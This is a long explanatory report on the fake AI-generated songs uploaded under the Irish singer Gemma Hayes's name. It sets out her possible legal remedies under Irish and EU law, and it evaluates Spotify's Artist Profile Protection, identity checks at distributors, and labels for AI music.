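If she won, the *Copyright and Related Rights Act, 2000* (Irish Statute Book) would allow the court to award her damages "or other relief" as an author under section 137 or as a performer under section 319. That relief might include an order to take the songs down. She might not need to go to the High Court, which is expensive. Arthur Cox's *Legal update copyright act July 2019* (2019) says that the Circuit Court can hear certain intellectual property claims worth up to €75,000 and the District Court those up to €15,000.

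### Why ordinary copyright may not help

To win a copyright case, Hayes would have to show that somebody had used all or a substantial part of something she owned, such as a melody, a lyric or a recording. Nobody has reported finding any such material of hers in the fake songs. Copyright doesn't protect a genre, a band's line-up or a name. It can protect a recording of a voice but not the voice itself, as Mondaq's *The Sound Of Ownership* explains about British law, which is similar.

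The company behind the generator may have copied her albums to train it. Danny O'Donoghue of the Irish band The Script said he had discovered that five major AI companies had used 125 of his and the band's songs for training, according to LBC's *The Script frontman backs Sinn Féin’s artificial intelligence motion*. Hayes has not said that this happened to her music. If it did, her claim would be against the AI company, not the uploader, and would raise difficult questions about the exceptions in Irish law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Winning that claim would not remove *Melancholy in Stereo* from her profile.

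### Passing off

Judges developed passing off, the wrong that Britain's Musicians' Union identified in Portman's case, through court decisions, so no single Irish statute defines it. Hayes would have to prove three things:

- She has goodwill, meaning a reputation that attracts customers.
- The uploader misrepresented the songs as hers in a way likely to deceive the public.
- This damaged her goodwill or is likely to.

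The second is easy to show, because some of her followers believed the songs were hers, and even fans who recognised the fake had played the songs because of her name.

Little-known musicians, such as a singer with one self-released EP, can struggle to prove the goodwill needed for a passing off claim. The law firm CMS, writing about the UK, says that passing off helps well-known artists but rarely lesser-known performers. Irish judges often follow English decisions in this area. Hayes's albums, Mercury Prize nomination and regular listeners should be enough to show goodwill.

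Damage is harder to measure. Hayes's lost royalties are probably tiny, and nobody has shown any other financial loss. But a court can accept likely harm to a reputation as damage, and it can order the defendant to stop even when the financial loss is small. It can also award damages or make the defendant hand over the profits.

The principle dates back to at least 1816, when Lord Byron obtained an injunction in England against a publisher who was advertising poems under Byron's name that Byron had not written. Byron knew who the publisher was, however, whereas a musician may not know who released the fake songs.

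### Defamation

Under Ireland's Defamation Act 2009, a statement is defamatory if it tends to injure a person's reputation "in the eyes of reasonable members of society". Hayes would have to prove that somebody published such a statement about her to at least one other person, but not that it caused her financial loss.

Hayes would find it difficult to make a defamation case out of her complaint that the songs discredit her as an artist. A song under her name implies only that she made it, and reasonable people don't usually think badly of someone for releasing a bland record. An English case from 1913 gives her some support. A magazine had printed another person's story under a well-known writer's name, and the court accepted that this could be defamatory if it made readers think he was a hack. Her claim would be much stronger if the lyrics had been racist or obscene.

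Hayes could sue the uploader and perhaps the services, although a service has a defence of innocent publication if it took reasonable care and didn't know about the problem. That defence gets weaker after she complains. She normally has one year from publication to sue, which here means until late October 2027.

The possible remedies for defamation include damages, a correction and an order against further publication. Mondaq's *A Landmark Moment For Press Freedom In Ireland* reports that a jury awarded the politician Gerry Adams €100,000 against the BBC, over a far more serious allegation. Supreme Court guidance from 2022 sets damages for very moderate defamation at up to €50,000, and Hayes could expect an award near the bottom of that range, if she won at all.

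A reform that passed both houses of the Irish parliament on 11 February 2026 ends juries in High Court defamation cases. It also introduces a "serious harm" test, but only for companies and other corporate bodies, according to Mondaq's *Defamation Law Overhauled*. An individual musician like Hayes would not have to meet it.

### Data protection

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a musician's name is personal data, and so is false information about her. The legal scholar Alma Eggers made a similar point to taz about deepfakes in Germany. The GDPR requires whoever decides how to use personal data, called the controller, to keep it accurate. Hayes could ask a streaming service to correct the credits or erase her name from the songs. The service would normally have to answer within a month, and if it refused, she could complain to Ireland's Data Protection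 Commission or go to court.

This claim's one real advantage is that she can bring it against a company she can identify. She would have to prove that the information is about her, that it is wrong and that the service is a controller. The service might reply that it only displays what the distributor sent, as Spotify does when musicians ask it to fix credits. That reply has become riskier since December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Somebody had posted a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace should have checked, before publishing it, whether the advertiser was the woman or had her consent.

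That duty to check in advance applied because the advertisement contained especially sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A false drum credit isn't that kind of data, but the reasoning still makes it harder for a service to claim that it isn't responsible for the names on its pages.

Spotify could correct the data without deleting the songs, by replacing Hayes's name with another. That would deal with most of her complaint, but the uploader could keep earning royalties. Compensation is also likely to be small. In 2023 an Irish court awarded €2,000 to a worker whose employer had shown CCTV footage of him to colleagues.

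### Criminal deception

Hayes called the impersonation criminal, and she may well be right. Section 6 of Ireland's Criminal Justice (Theft and Fraud Offences) Act 2001 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to dishonestly induce someone to do something by deception, with the intention of making a gain or causing a loss. Someone who told a distributor that they were Gemma Hayes, or had her permission, to collect royalties would seem to have committed this offence. Intending to make money is enough to meet the gain requirement, even if the songs earned only $30.

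Prosecutors, not Hayes, would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The offence requires the deception to induce "another" to act, which usually means a person. If software at the distributor and the services accepted the songs without anybody looking at them, a defence lawyer could argue that the uploader had deceived only machines. Section 9 of the same Act avoids this problem by making it an offence to operate a computer dishonestly for gain, but the computer has to be in Ireland.

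Fraud law also treats the person who lost money as the main victim. RDJ's *Ireland's Deepfake Bill* (2026), an article by an Irish law firm, describes a pensioner who loses his savings to a fake celebrity advertisement. Fraud law may help him, but it offers the celebrity nothing comparable. In Hayes's case, the people who lost money are the musicians who shared the royalty pool, and each lost a tiny fraction of a cent. The Gardaí are unlikely to prioritise such losses, whereas the US prosecutors of Michael Smith had a local suspect and millions of dollars to pursue.

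### Suing someone nobody can name

Hayes can't serve court papers on an unknown person. The usual solution is a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 English case, which makes a company caught up in somebody else's wrongdoing identify the wrongdoer. In 2020, for instance, the Irish High Court ordered Twitter to identify whoever was running an account that posed as the courier company Fastway. The Irish Examiner's *Government to progress bill that would ban online deepfakes* mentions that Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, went to the High Court over scam advertisements that used his name and image. He sued Google, which had carried them, and sought information about the people behind them.

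Hayes might need two such orders, one to make a streaming service name the distributor, unless it did so voluntarily, and another to make the distributor name its customer. If the distributor is American, she might need to get the second order from an American court. The applicant usually pays the costs, which can easily reach thousands of euros, and Hayes might get only a false name, a disposable email address and a payment account.

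If whoever released the songs did turn out to be in Indonesia, Hayes could win in Ireland and still collect nothing, because Indonesian courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments. She would have to sue again there. Eggers told taz that national law is of limited use against worldwide infringements, and that for little-known artists even pursuing a case can take an enormous effort.

Courts can also make orders against companies whose services a wrongdoer uses. Irish regulations from 2012 let the owner of a copyright or related right seek an injunction against such a company, according to a notice Ireland sent to the World Trade Organization. Those regulations implement an EU directive that does not cover moral rights, and the right to object to false attribution is a moral right. Hayes would therefore probably have to rely on the court's general power to grant injunctions, for example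 in a passing off case.

### What must a service do after a complaint?

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online services of all sizes since February 2024. Under the Act, a hosting service, meaning one that stores material at its users' request, is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or block access to the content to keep this protection. The Act doesn't require services to search for illegal content. Illegal content includes material that breaches national civil law, such as the law of passing off in Ireland.

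Every hosting service must let people report illegal content electronically. Hayes's notice should include:

- the exact web address of each song
- an explanation of why it is illegal, such as "this recording is falsely presented as mine, which is passing off in Irish law"
- her name and email address
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The service has to confirm that it received the notice, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell her the result and how to challenge it. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days. A notice counts as giving the service knowledge only if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A complaint that the songs sound bland and soulless would not be enough, so Hayes should include proof of identity and a plain statement that she did not make or approve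 them.

Spotify's content mismatch form and the other services' ordinary forms may not ask for all this, so it is safer to use each service's form for illegal content as well.

These rules cover YouTube, since its users upload videos, and in 2023 the European Commission put it on the first list of "very large" platforms, which have extra duties. Spotify and Apple Music were not on that list, and it is less clear whether the rules cover their music catalogues. They could argue that they are more like shops, because they license recordings from distributors and record companies and sell access to them. But a distributor that sends in thousands of unchecked songs looks a lot like a user uploading files. If a court decided that Spotify's catalogue was not hosting, the notice rules would not apply to it, but Spotify would also lose the protection from liability that goes with them. Hayes could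 then argue that Spotify was responsible for the songs from the day they appeared.

A user in Ireland can complain to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, about Apple, YouTube or Spotify. It supervises Apple and YouTube's owner, Google, because their European companies are in Cork and Dublin, and it shares supervision of YouTube with the European Commission. Spotify is Swedish, so Coimisiún na Meán would pass a complaint about it to the Swedish regulator. These regulators mainly check whether a company's system for handling notices works. They don't usually decide whether a particular song should come down, so a complaint is unlikely to be the fastest way to get one removed.

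An online platform must also review its decision free of charge if the person who sent the notice asks. After that, that person can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding.

### Does the EU's AI Act require a label?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A streaming service that only carries the song has neither duty.

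The rules for users took effect on 2 August 2026, before the Hayes songs appeared. But the EU's governments and parliament had agreed in May to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. One of those generators could therefore have lawfully produced *Champagne and Cheap Perfume* without a mark in October.

The fake songs may not be deepfakes in the legal sense. The Act's definition covers AI-generated audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. The songs were falsely presented as authentic, but nobody has said the voice resembles Hayes's. The uploader could argue that putting her name on the songs does not make the audio resemble her.

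A duty to disclose does little to stop someone who has already lied about who they are, because admitting on the upload form that the song was AI-made might attract attention and lose them the royalties. A regulator could later punish the failure to disclose as a second breach, but would have to find the person first. Eggers told taz that the EU chose labels over a ban because a ban could in some circumstances conflict with freedom of expression and of the press.

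Machine-readable marks are more promising because they don't depend on the uploader's honesty, but they work only if they survive editing and the uploader used a generator that adds them. Ireland has yet to settle who will enforce the Act. The record industry association IRMA has asked parliament to make sure the planned Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 clearly lists which authority is responsible for what.

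### Would Denmark's new law have helped?

Denmark has gone further than Ireland by giving people rights over imitations of themselves. According to taz, the recently passed law protects everybody against deepfakes and gives performers a specific right similar to those they have in their recordings. The Journal's *Siobhan McSweeney and Nicola Coughlan among those backing campaign against AI* reports that the reform lets people demand the removal of unauthorised AI content and seek compensation.

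Under a Danish-style right, a musician would mainly have to show that the imitation was realistic and that she hadn't consented to it. She wouldn't have to prove goodwill, as passing off requires, or a live performance, as section 314 does. This would suit Murphy Campbell, whose performances somebody apparently turned into AI covers with an altered voice. It would suit Hayes less well, because the fake songs used her name and genre but, as far as anyone has reported, not her voice. The Danish law also applies only in Denmark, and it doesn't make an anonymous uploader easier to find.

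Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *Can Someone Digitally Copy Your Face And Voice?* (2026) reports that Cyprus is also using copyright law against deepfakes. Eggers thinks the most realistic option for the EU is a minimum standard based on the Danish model, but sees no prospect of a worldwide rule because American and European legal traditions differ so much.

### The Irish bill on voice and image

Ireland is considering a criminal offence instead. Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament for the governing party Fianna Fáil, introduced the *Protection of Voice and Image Bill 2025* (Oireachtas, 2025) on 1 April 2025. Its full official title refers to misuse of a person's "name, photograph, voice or likeness". The word "name" could make the bill more useful to Hayes than the Danish law.

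RDJ describes two offences. The first is knowingly using somebody's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent for commercial or political gain. The second is distributing software built mainly to generate a person's likeness without their consent. The second probably doesn't cover ordinary music generators, since most people use them to make songs that don't imitate anyone in particular.

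The first offence seems to fit the fake Hayes songs, although that may depend on the bill's final wording. The Oireachtas' *Protection of Voice and Image Bill 2025* (2025) records that Byrne listed advertising, political messaging, fundraising, influencing public opinion and selling goods and services when he introduced the bill. Collecting royalties from a streaming service is arguably a form of selling, but a clearer reference to royalties would remove the doubt. RDJ counts AI-generated tracks that use singers' voices without permission among the bill's obvious targets.

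The bill is not yet law. In January 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to digitally undress women and children, the head of the parliamentary committee on AI asked the government to speed it up (*Calls to fast track Bill to criminalise harmful misuse of someone’s voice*, The Irish Times, 2026). The Dáil, the lower house, approved its general principles in June 2026. In early November, the bill still had to go through detailed examination and the upper house. The Irish constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not apply to what the uploader did in October 2026.

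The Irish Music Rights Organisation (IMRO), which collects royalties for songwriters, supports the bill. Its chief executive, Victor Finn, argues in Charlie Byrne's *IMRO Welcomes the strong recognition of Music Creators rights* that AI can now copy musicians' identities faster and on a larger scale than ever before, and that artists have a basic right to control the use of their own voice. Bourke called the bill a step towards a personality right, which would protect people whether or not they owned the original recording or photograph.

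The government let the bill proceed but has doubts about it. The junior justice minister, Catherine Ardagh, told the Dáil she was "not convinced" that a new offence was necessarily the best strategy. She pointed to existing laws on defamation and intimate images, and said that criminal law applies only after a deepfake has caused harm. Those laws are of little use to Hayes, because defamation is one of her weaker claims. Ardagh's point about timing is stronger, since a prosecution in 2028 would not have removed the songs in October 2026.

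RDJ supports the bill but thinks enforcement will be the main obstacle, because the culprits are usually anonymous and often abroad. It suggests requiring platforms to suspend reported content while they review it, with real financial penalties for those that don't. That would probably have helped Hayes more than any new offence. Like the immediate removal Hayes asked for, it would need a safeguard against false reports.

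A famous performer's lawyers could also use a broad right to one's own voice against an honest singer who naturally sounds similar. A right limited to false claims about who made a recording would avoid this problem and still cover the Hayes songs. Ireland already has something close to it in sections 113 and 314. Parliament could help by amending section 314 to cover recordings that contain no live performance.

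### The July 2026 motion

In July 2026 the Dáil debated a motion from the opposition party Sinn Féin, "Protecting the Copyright of Irish Artists in the era of Artificial Intelligence", but the debate was mostly about a different part of the problem. The Irish Post's *Danny O'Donoghue backs motion to protect Irish artists from AI* reports that the motion's sponsor, Aengus Ó Snodaigh, wanted the government to protect artists' copyright and incomes, keep state arts funding away from AI-made content and involve the creative sector in AI policy. *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists* (Glynn, 2026) reports that the debate took place on 14 July and that the Dáil adopted the motion unanimously.

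A motion expresses the Dáil's opinion but does not change the law. This one was mainly about companies that train AI on songs without permission or payment. Even if the government carried it out in full, a stranger could still make a song with a generator trained entirely on licensed music and put it on Hayes's profile.

Highland Radio's *‘Greatest art heist in history’ claim as Dáil debates AI use* (2026) reports that the minister Charlie McConalogue welcomed the motion and said Ireland would make protecting creators a priority of its presidency of the Council of the EU. Another minister, James Lawless, told reporters that the problem needed European regulation and that an opposition proposal in the Dáil's last week before the summer would not solve it. Ireland has little time to act during its presidency, which ends on 31 December 2026.

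Some people in the music business doubt that Ireland wants to lead on regulating AI. In November 2026, industry witnesses told a parliamentary committee that other countries see Ireland as a light-touch regulator because its economy relies on technology companies. The committee planned to question the Department of Enterprise about this, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026).

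## Can streaming services stop fake songs before they appear?

A streaming service could stop most fake songs by asking the musician before it adds a release to her profile. Spotify now has a tool for this, Artist Profile Protection, but opened it to all artists three weeks after the fake Hayes songs appeared. By default, a release still goes live if nobody responds to the notice. Spotify says no other streaming service has an equivalent. Identity checks by distributors could protect every service at once, but existing checks are patchy.

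### How Artist Profile Protection works

Spotify began testing the tool with a limited group in March 2026 and opened it to all artists on 17 November, according to *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (Houghton, 2026). It is free and optional. Only an Admin or Editor of the musician's Spotify for Artists team can switch it on, which takes about a minute, according to the Dutch guide *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes* (Hans, 2026).

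In the default setting, "Review releases", the tool works like this:

1. A distributor delivers a release that lists the musician as an artist.
2. Spotify emails the musician's team, which can look at the release in Spotify for Artists and see which company delivered it.
3. If the release isn't the musician's, someone on the team clicks "Remove". They can do this before the release date or up to 28 days after it.
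4. Spotify takes the musician's name off the release. It then disappears from her profile, and Spotify stops counting it in her statistics and recommending it to her listeners.

If nobody does anything, the release goes live on schedule under the musician's name.

The tool also covers featured artists and remixers, so it might have helped Joy Wants Eternity, the Seattle band that a stranger listed as a collaborator on his album.

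An advanced setting, "Block releases", reverses the default by preventing a release from listing the musician as an artist until her team approves it. EmuBands' *Spotify Artist Profile Protection* warns that an approval can take up to 24 hours to process.

Musicians who use "Block releases" also get an artist key, a unique code they can share with distributors they trust. When a distributor includes the key in a release's metadata, Spotify treats the release as already approved. DistroKid's upload form has a field for the key in the section that asks whether the artist is already on Spotify. The Hearing Things reporter was able to claim to be Wild Pink at roughly that point in the form, just by saying so.

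The key is much better evidence than the profile identifier, which anyone can look up. But the key only works while it stays secret, and musicians who collaborate a lot may have to share it widely. DistroKid suggests asking collaborators for their keys before uploading a joint release. Someone who got Hayes's key could presumably put songs on her profile without her approval, at least until she asked Spotify for a new one.

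### How Spotify changed the default

The tool was stricter at first. In June 2026, Spotify told musicians on its help page that if they took no action on a release that needed approval, "it will not list you as an artist". That rule was still on the page on 27 July, but by 10 September Spotify had reversed it, and an unanswered release went live with the musician's name on it. Only the advanced setting, which Spotify was testing with a limited group, still required approval.

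Spotify doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the likely reason is that the old rule held up genuine releases. CD Baby had warned musicians in the beta that forgetting to review a release could delay or block their own music. At the November launch, Spotify told Music Week that it had worked with thousands of artists to make profiles easier to protect without disrupting release schedules.

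The better default depends on how often a musician releases music. Suppose a singer puts out five singles a year, somebody uploads one fake a year under her name, and her team misses one notice in five. With "Block releases" and no artist key, about one of her own singles would be late each year, but no fakes would get through. With "Review releases", none of her singles would be late, but a fake would appear about once every five years. Many singers would prefer the occasional fake, especially if they could remove it with one click.

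A band that has split up has no new singles to delay, so "Block releases" has almost no downside for it. The artist key also removes most of the downside for an active singer, because releases from her usual distributor no longer need manual approval. Spotify could therefore have kept the stricter default and encouraged musicians to use the key, but anyone who forgot to set it up would still have risked a late release.

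It is unclear how many musicians can now use the stricter setting, "Block releases". In late November, Spotify's help page described it as a test with a limited group, but the same page also still described the whole tool as a limited beta, which was out of date. Hans also reported the day after the launch that "Block releases" was a limited test. Music Week and EmuBands mention no such limit. A musician may therefore turn the tool on and find only the weaker setting available.

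### What would the tool have done for Hayes?

Hayes probably didn't have the tool in October. It was still in beta, and she told The Irish Times that she lacked the software major artists use to block such releases. If she had been in the beta, whether the tool stopped the songs would have depended on the setting and on whether anyone read the email in time.

Spotify usually takes a few days to process a delivery, so the notice might have arrived in the week before Sunday 25 October. With "Review releases", her manager could have opened the notice, seen three unfamiliar songs and clicked "Remove" next to each release. The songs would not have appeared on her Spotify profile, and Spotify would not have alerted the fan who played all three to try to understand her new sound.

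If her team had missed the notice, the songs would still have gone live on Sunday despite "Review releases", and Spotify would still have promoted them to her followers. But on Monday, her manager could have removed her name himself instead of asking Spotify to do it. He would have had until 22 November to do so. Spotify doesn't say how long removals take, but this would probably have been faster, since the songs were still up on Tuesday even though Spotify had responded quickly.

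With Spotify's "Block releases" setting on, the songs could not have listed Hayes without her approval, even if she had missed the notice. They might not have appeared on Spotify at all, because a main artist who uses the setting has to approve a release before it can go live for anyone listed on it.

Neither setting would have directly affected Apple Music or YouTube, so the fan who got excited about an Apple Music notification would still have received it. The Spotify notice could have helped indirectly by showing which company had delivered the songs. Hayes could then have asked that company to withdraw them from every service, perhaps before the Sunday. She would also have had a lead that might otherwise require a court order, although Spotify can name a delivery platform instead of the distributor the uploader used.

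The launch came just in time to be of some use against the three songs, if they were still online. On 17 November they would have been up for 23 days, and Hans writes that the tool works retroactively within the 28-day limit. DistroKid's guide, which describes the older version, says that version affects only newly delivered releases, so the tool may not have worked for songs that arrived before Hayes switched it on.

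The tool should be more useful for her acoustic album. If Spotify offers her "Block releases", she could turn it on now and give the key to her own distributor. The album could then go out without manual approval, while a stranger's release under her name would still need her approval.

### Where the protection has gaps

Artist Profile Protection covers only Spotify. Sam Duboff, who heads marketing and policy at Spotify for Artists, told Music Week that Spotify was the "first and only streaming service" with a solution to this problem. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Apple's guides don't contradict him. Apple's *Manage your artist content and profile* describes a section where musicians can see every song, album and video on their page, and so could spot a fake, but it mentions no way to approve a release before it appears. YouTube's option to report a release that isn't yours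 also covers only songs already on the channel. When Amazon Music replied to Maiberg's test in September, it mentioned detection and monitoring but not approval by artists.

Hans warns that a release that a musician refuses on Spotify can still appear under her name on Apple Music, Deezer or YouTube Music. It can also stay on Spotify if it lists other artists, because the tool removes the musician's name but not necessarily the recording.

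The musician also has to switch the tool on, which is a serious problem for profiles that nobody manages. Hans gives the example of the Dutch band Moke, which broke up some time ago but whose page now gets new releases from AI artists. *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming* (Chow, 2026) reports that somebody uploaded AI songs to the page of Uncle Tupelo, a band that split up in the 1990s. Bender's petition mentions a fake on the page of the songwriter Blaze Foley, who died in 1989.

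In June, Spotify recommended the tool to musicians who were not actively releasing music. But CD Baby reported that Spotify recommended it only to those who actively manage their catalogue. Hayes fits both, since she is between albums and has a manager. Foley fits only the first. His heirs could ask for access to his profile, but they would have to know about the tool and keep reading Spotify's emails for years.

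Spotify could protect these pages by holding every new release by a musician who has died, or who has released nothing for ten years, until somebody with authority approves it. This would delay some posthumous albums and reunion releases, but it would affect few genuine releases, and a delay of a few days matters less after a ten-year gap.

Spotify also exempts some providers. In June, it required approval for releases from "most, but not all" of them, and in late November it still warned that musicians might be unable to remove or approve releases from some providers. Its help pages don't name them, so musicians can't tell how large the exemption is, but an impostor could find an exempt distributor by trial and error.

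EmuBands describes another exception. Tracks similar to ones already live on a musician's Spotify profile can sometimes go live without a notice. This helps a musician who moves her catalogue to a new distributor. It might also let through a slightly altered copy of a real song, although nobody has reported this. The exception wouldn't have covered the three fake Hayes songs unless they closely resembled her own recordings.

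There is no good evidence yet of how well the tool works. Spotify doesn't appear to have published how many musicians use it, how many fakes they have removed or how many got through. In the launch coverage, managers of artists such as Samia and Evan Honer welcome the extra control but give no results. Houghton thinks the real test is whether the notices and the opt-in system work across millions of profiles. The tool had been open to everyone for less than three weeks by early December, so it is too early to judge. A fair test would compare similar musicians with and without it, since those who switch it on are probably more likely to be targets.

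### Could distributors check who is uploading?

Paul Bender wants distributors and streaming services to stop the fakes earlier. In the introduction to his petition, he calls for a reliable authentication system, "such as two factor or otherwise". In the open letter below it, signatories including Chaka Khan, Anderson .Paak and Jacob Collier demand "a functional authentication system" for uploads to artist profiles, and legal penalties for companies that don't introduce one. Bender told Sainsbury that removing fakes one at a time was like leaving the door open and trying to kill a million mosquitoes.

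Emily Portman also blames the lack of identity checks at distributors, according to The Star's *AI fakes flooding playlists*. Such checks would have a big advantage over Artist Profile Protection, because a distributor that rejected the Hayes songs would not have delivered them to Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube.

Some distributors do check identity, in different ways:

- eMastered asks for a photo of a passport or driving licence, but only when a music platform requires verification. If the stage name differs from the legal name, the customer must also send a link that connects the two.
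- *Verifying My Identity*, a help page for another distribution service, describes a stricter procedure with an identity document and a live selfie. The service requires it only for accounts it picks out.
- Unchained Music sends every new artist a form after their first upload, asking for links to their social media and streaming pages. Those who have no such page must create one and post something on it.

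None of these is quite what Bender is asking for. A passport shows who the customer is, but not whether they may release music as Gemma Hayes. Stage names make this harder, because a name like "Lathe of Heaven" won't be on a passport. eMastered's extra link helps if somebody checks it carefully, but a link alone proves little, because anyone can copy the address of Hayes's Instagram page into a form. Unchained Music would also have to check that the customer controls the page, for instance by asking them to post a code there.

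Even so, a document check would discourage some impostors. Somebody who has shown a distributor their face and passport is much easier to sue or prosecute, and can't easily open another account after losing the first. A determined fraudster could still use a stolen document or pay someone else to sign up, much as Michael Smith paid people to fill in sign-up forms for his listening accounts.

Asking whoever controls the artist profile would be more reliable. The first time a DistroKid customer claimed to be Gemma Hayes, DistroKid could ask them to log in to her Spotify for Artists account, or Spotify could ask her to confirm the claim. A stranger would fail this check even with a genuine passport. The artist key already does much of this, but only for musicians with "Block releases".

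Apple could build something similar. It already verifies a person's identity or relationship to the artist, using evidence such as distributor connections and personal websites, before giving them control of an artist page. It therefore knows whom to ask about a new release on any claimed page.

### What are the objections to checking?

Checks would delay some releases. Music Week reports that Spotify sees easy switching between distributors as one of the benefits of open distribution, but a musician who switched the week before a release could miss the release date while waiting for approval. The delay would be much smaller if distributors checked each customer once per profile instead of for every song.

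If staff spent five minutes checking each upload, 99,000 uploads a day would take 8,250 hours, or the daily work of about 1,030 people. Checking only the first claim to an existing profile would take a small fraction of that time. An automated login would take even less, though staff would still have to help musicians who had lost access to their accounts.

Small artists could suffer most from a badly designed system. Distributors might pass the cost of document checks on to them, and some musicians don't want to send a passport to a company that charges a few dollars a month. But a new musician has no profile for an impostor to use, so their first release doesn't need to go through this check. In any case, Apple lets musicians claim a page only after their music has been live for at least five business days.

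Profile logins handle shared names better than passport checks do. Two singers called Emily Portman could both send valid passports, and the distributor still wouldn't know which profile to use for each. If each singer had to log in to her own profile, her songs would go to that profile.

This is harder than Bender's supporters sometimes make it sound. The YouTuber Anthony Fantano told his viewers that the problem could easily be fixed, and Sainsbury agrees that the technology is easy. The login itself probably is, but there are many distributors, and an impostor needs only one that doesn't use it. The streaming services would have to refuse unconfirmed releases from all of them, or at least keep those releases off existing profiles.

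### Could a service spot suspicious releases by itself?

Hayes asked in Hot Press why the services had no systems to spot fake music. A service could check each release for warning signs and ask the musician about it only when it found one. It wouldn't need to prove that AI made the song.

A change of distributor can be a sign of a fake. If every Gemma Hayes record had come through the same company and three songs arrived from another, Spotify could hold them until she confirmed them. Musicians do change distributors, so this would delay some genuine releases, but confirming one would take a single click. Credits for instruments she has never played on record might be a weaker sign, since musicians learn new instruments and record with guests.

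The same recording appearing under several names would be stronger evidence. The British singer Ormella told Chow that the AI song on her profile had also appeared on another singer-songwriter's pages, with different titles and artwork. Spotify can evidently compare new deliveries with existing tracks, because it recognises music that a distributor sends again. A similar comparison across different musicians' profiles could catch a fake the second time somebody used it. It would have to allow for compilations and guest appearances, and it would miss songs used only once.

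Ormella's fake got about 1,000 plays on its first day, which would have earned only a few dollars. A generator can make a new song in seconds, so reusing one saves little effort, and fraudsters would probably stop once services began checking for reuse.

### What would labels have told a fan?

AI labels and profile badges would have told Hayes's fans very little, and one badge might have made the fakes more convincing:

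- Apple Music has "AI Transparency Tags", which record labels and distributors must submit, according to Tom's Guide's *AI-generated music is flooding streaming services*. Somebody pretending to be Hayes had no reason to declare AI, so a fan would probably have seen no tag.
- YouTube Music puts a label on the player page when generative AI clearly created a song's composition or vocals. If the label was in use by October and YouTube had recognised the songs, a fan would have learned that AI made them.
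- Spotify's AI Credits let artists identify how they used AI in their work, as Fortune (2026) explains. They depend on the uploader's honesty too.
- Spotify's AI Persona badge concerns the artist's public identity, as Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains. Hayes is a real person, so her profile would correctly have had no badge, even with three fake songs on it.
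- Verified by Spotify, which the company announced on 30 April 2026, marks profiles with signs of a real artist, such as concert dates and linked social media accounts. Vice's *Spotify’s New Verify Badge Will Call Out AI-Generated Slop* (2026) reports that people at Spotify also review the profiles. These criteria concern the musician, not each release.

Hayes would probably qualify for the Verified badge, though no report mentions whether she has it. If she had it, a fan who doubted *Taxi to Piccadilly* might have seen the badge at the top of her page and concluded the song was real. Maiberg's test song appeared on a verified page.

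The YouTube label is the most useful of these, but it doesn't show who released a song. A musician who uses AI would get the same label on her own work.

A mark showing that the musician had approved a release would have been more useful to the fans who wrote to Hayes. Spotify already records approvals from musicians who use "Block releases", so it could show those approvals to listeners. But most genuine songs would lack the mark at first, so its absence would mean little until many more musicians used the tool.
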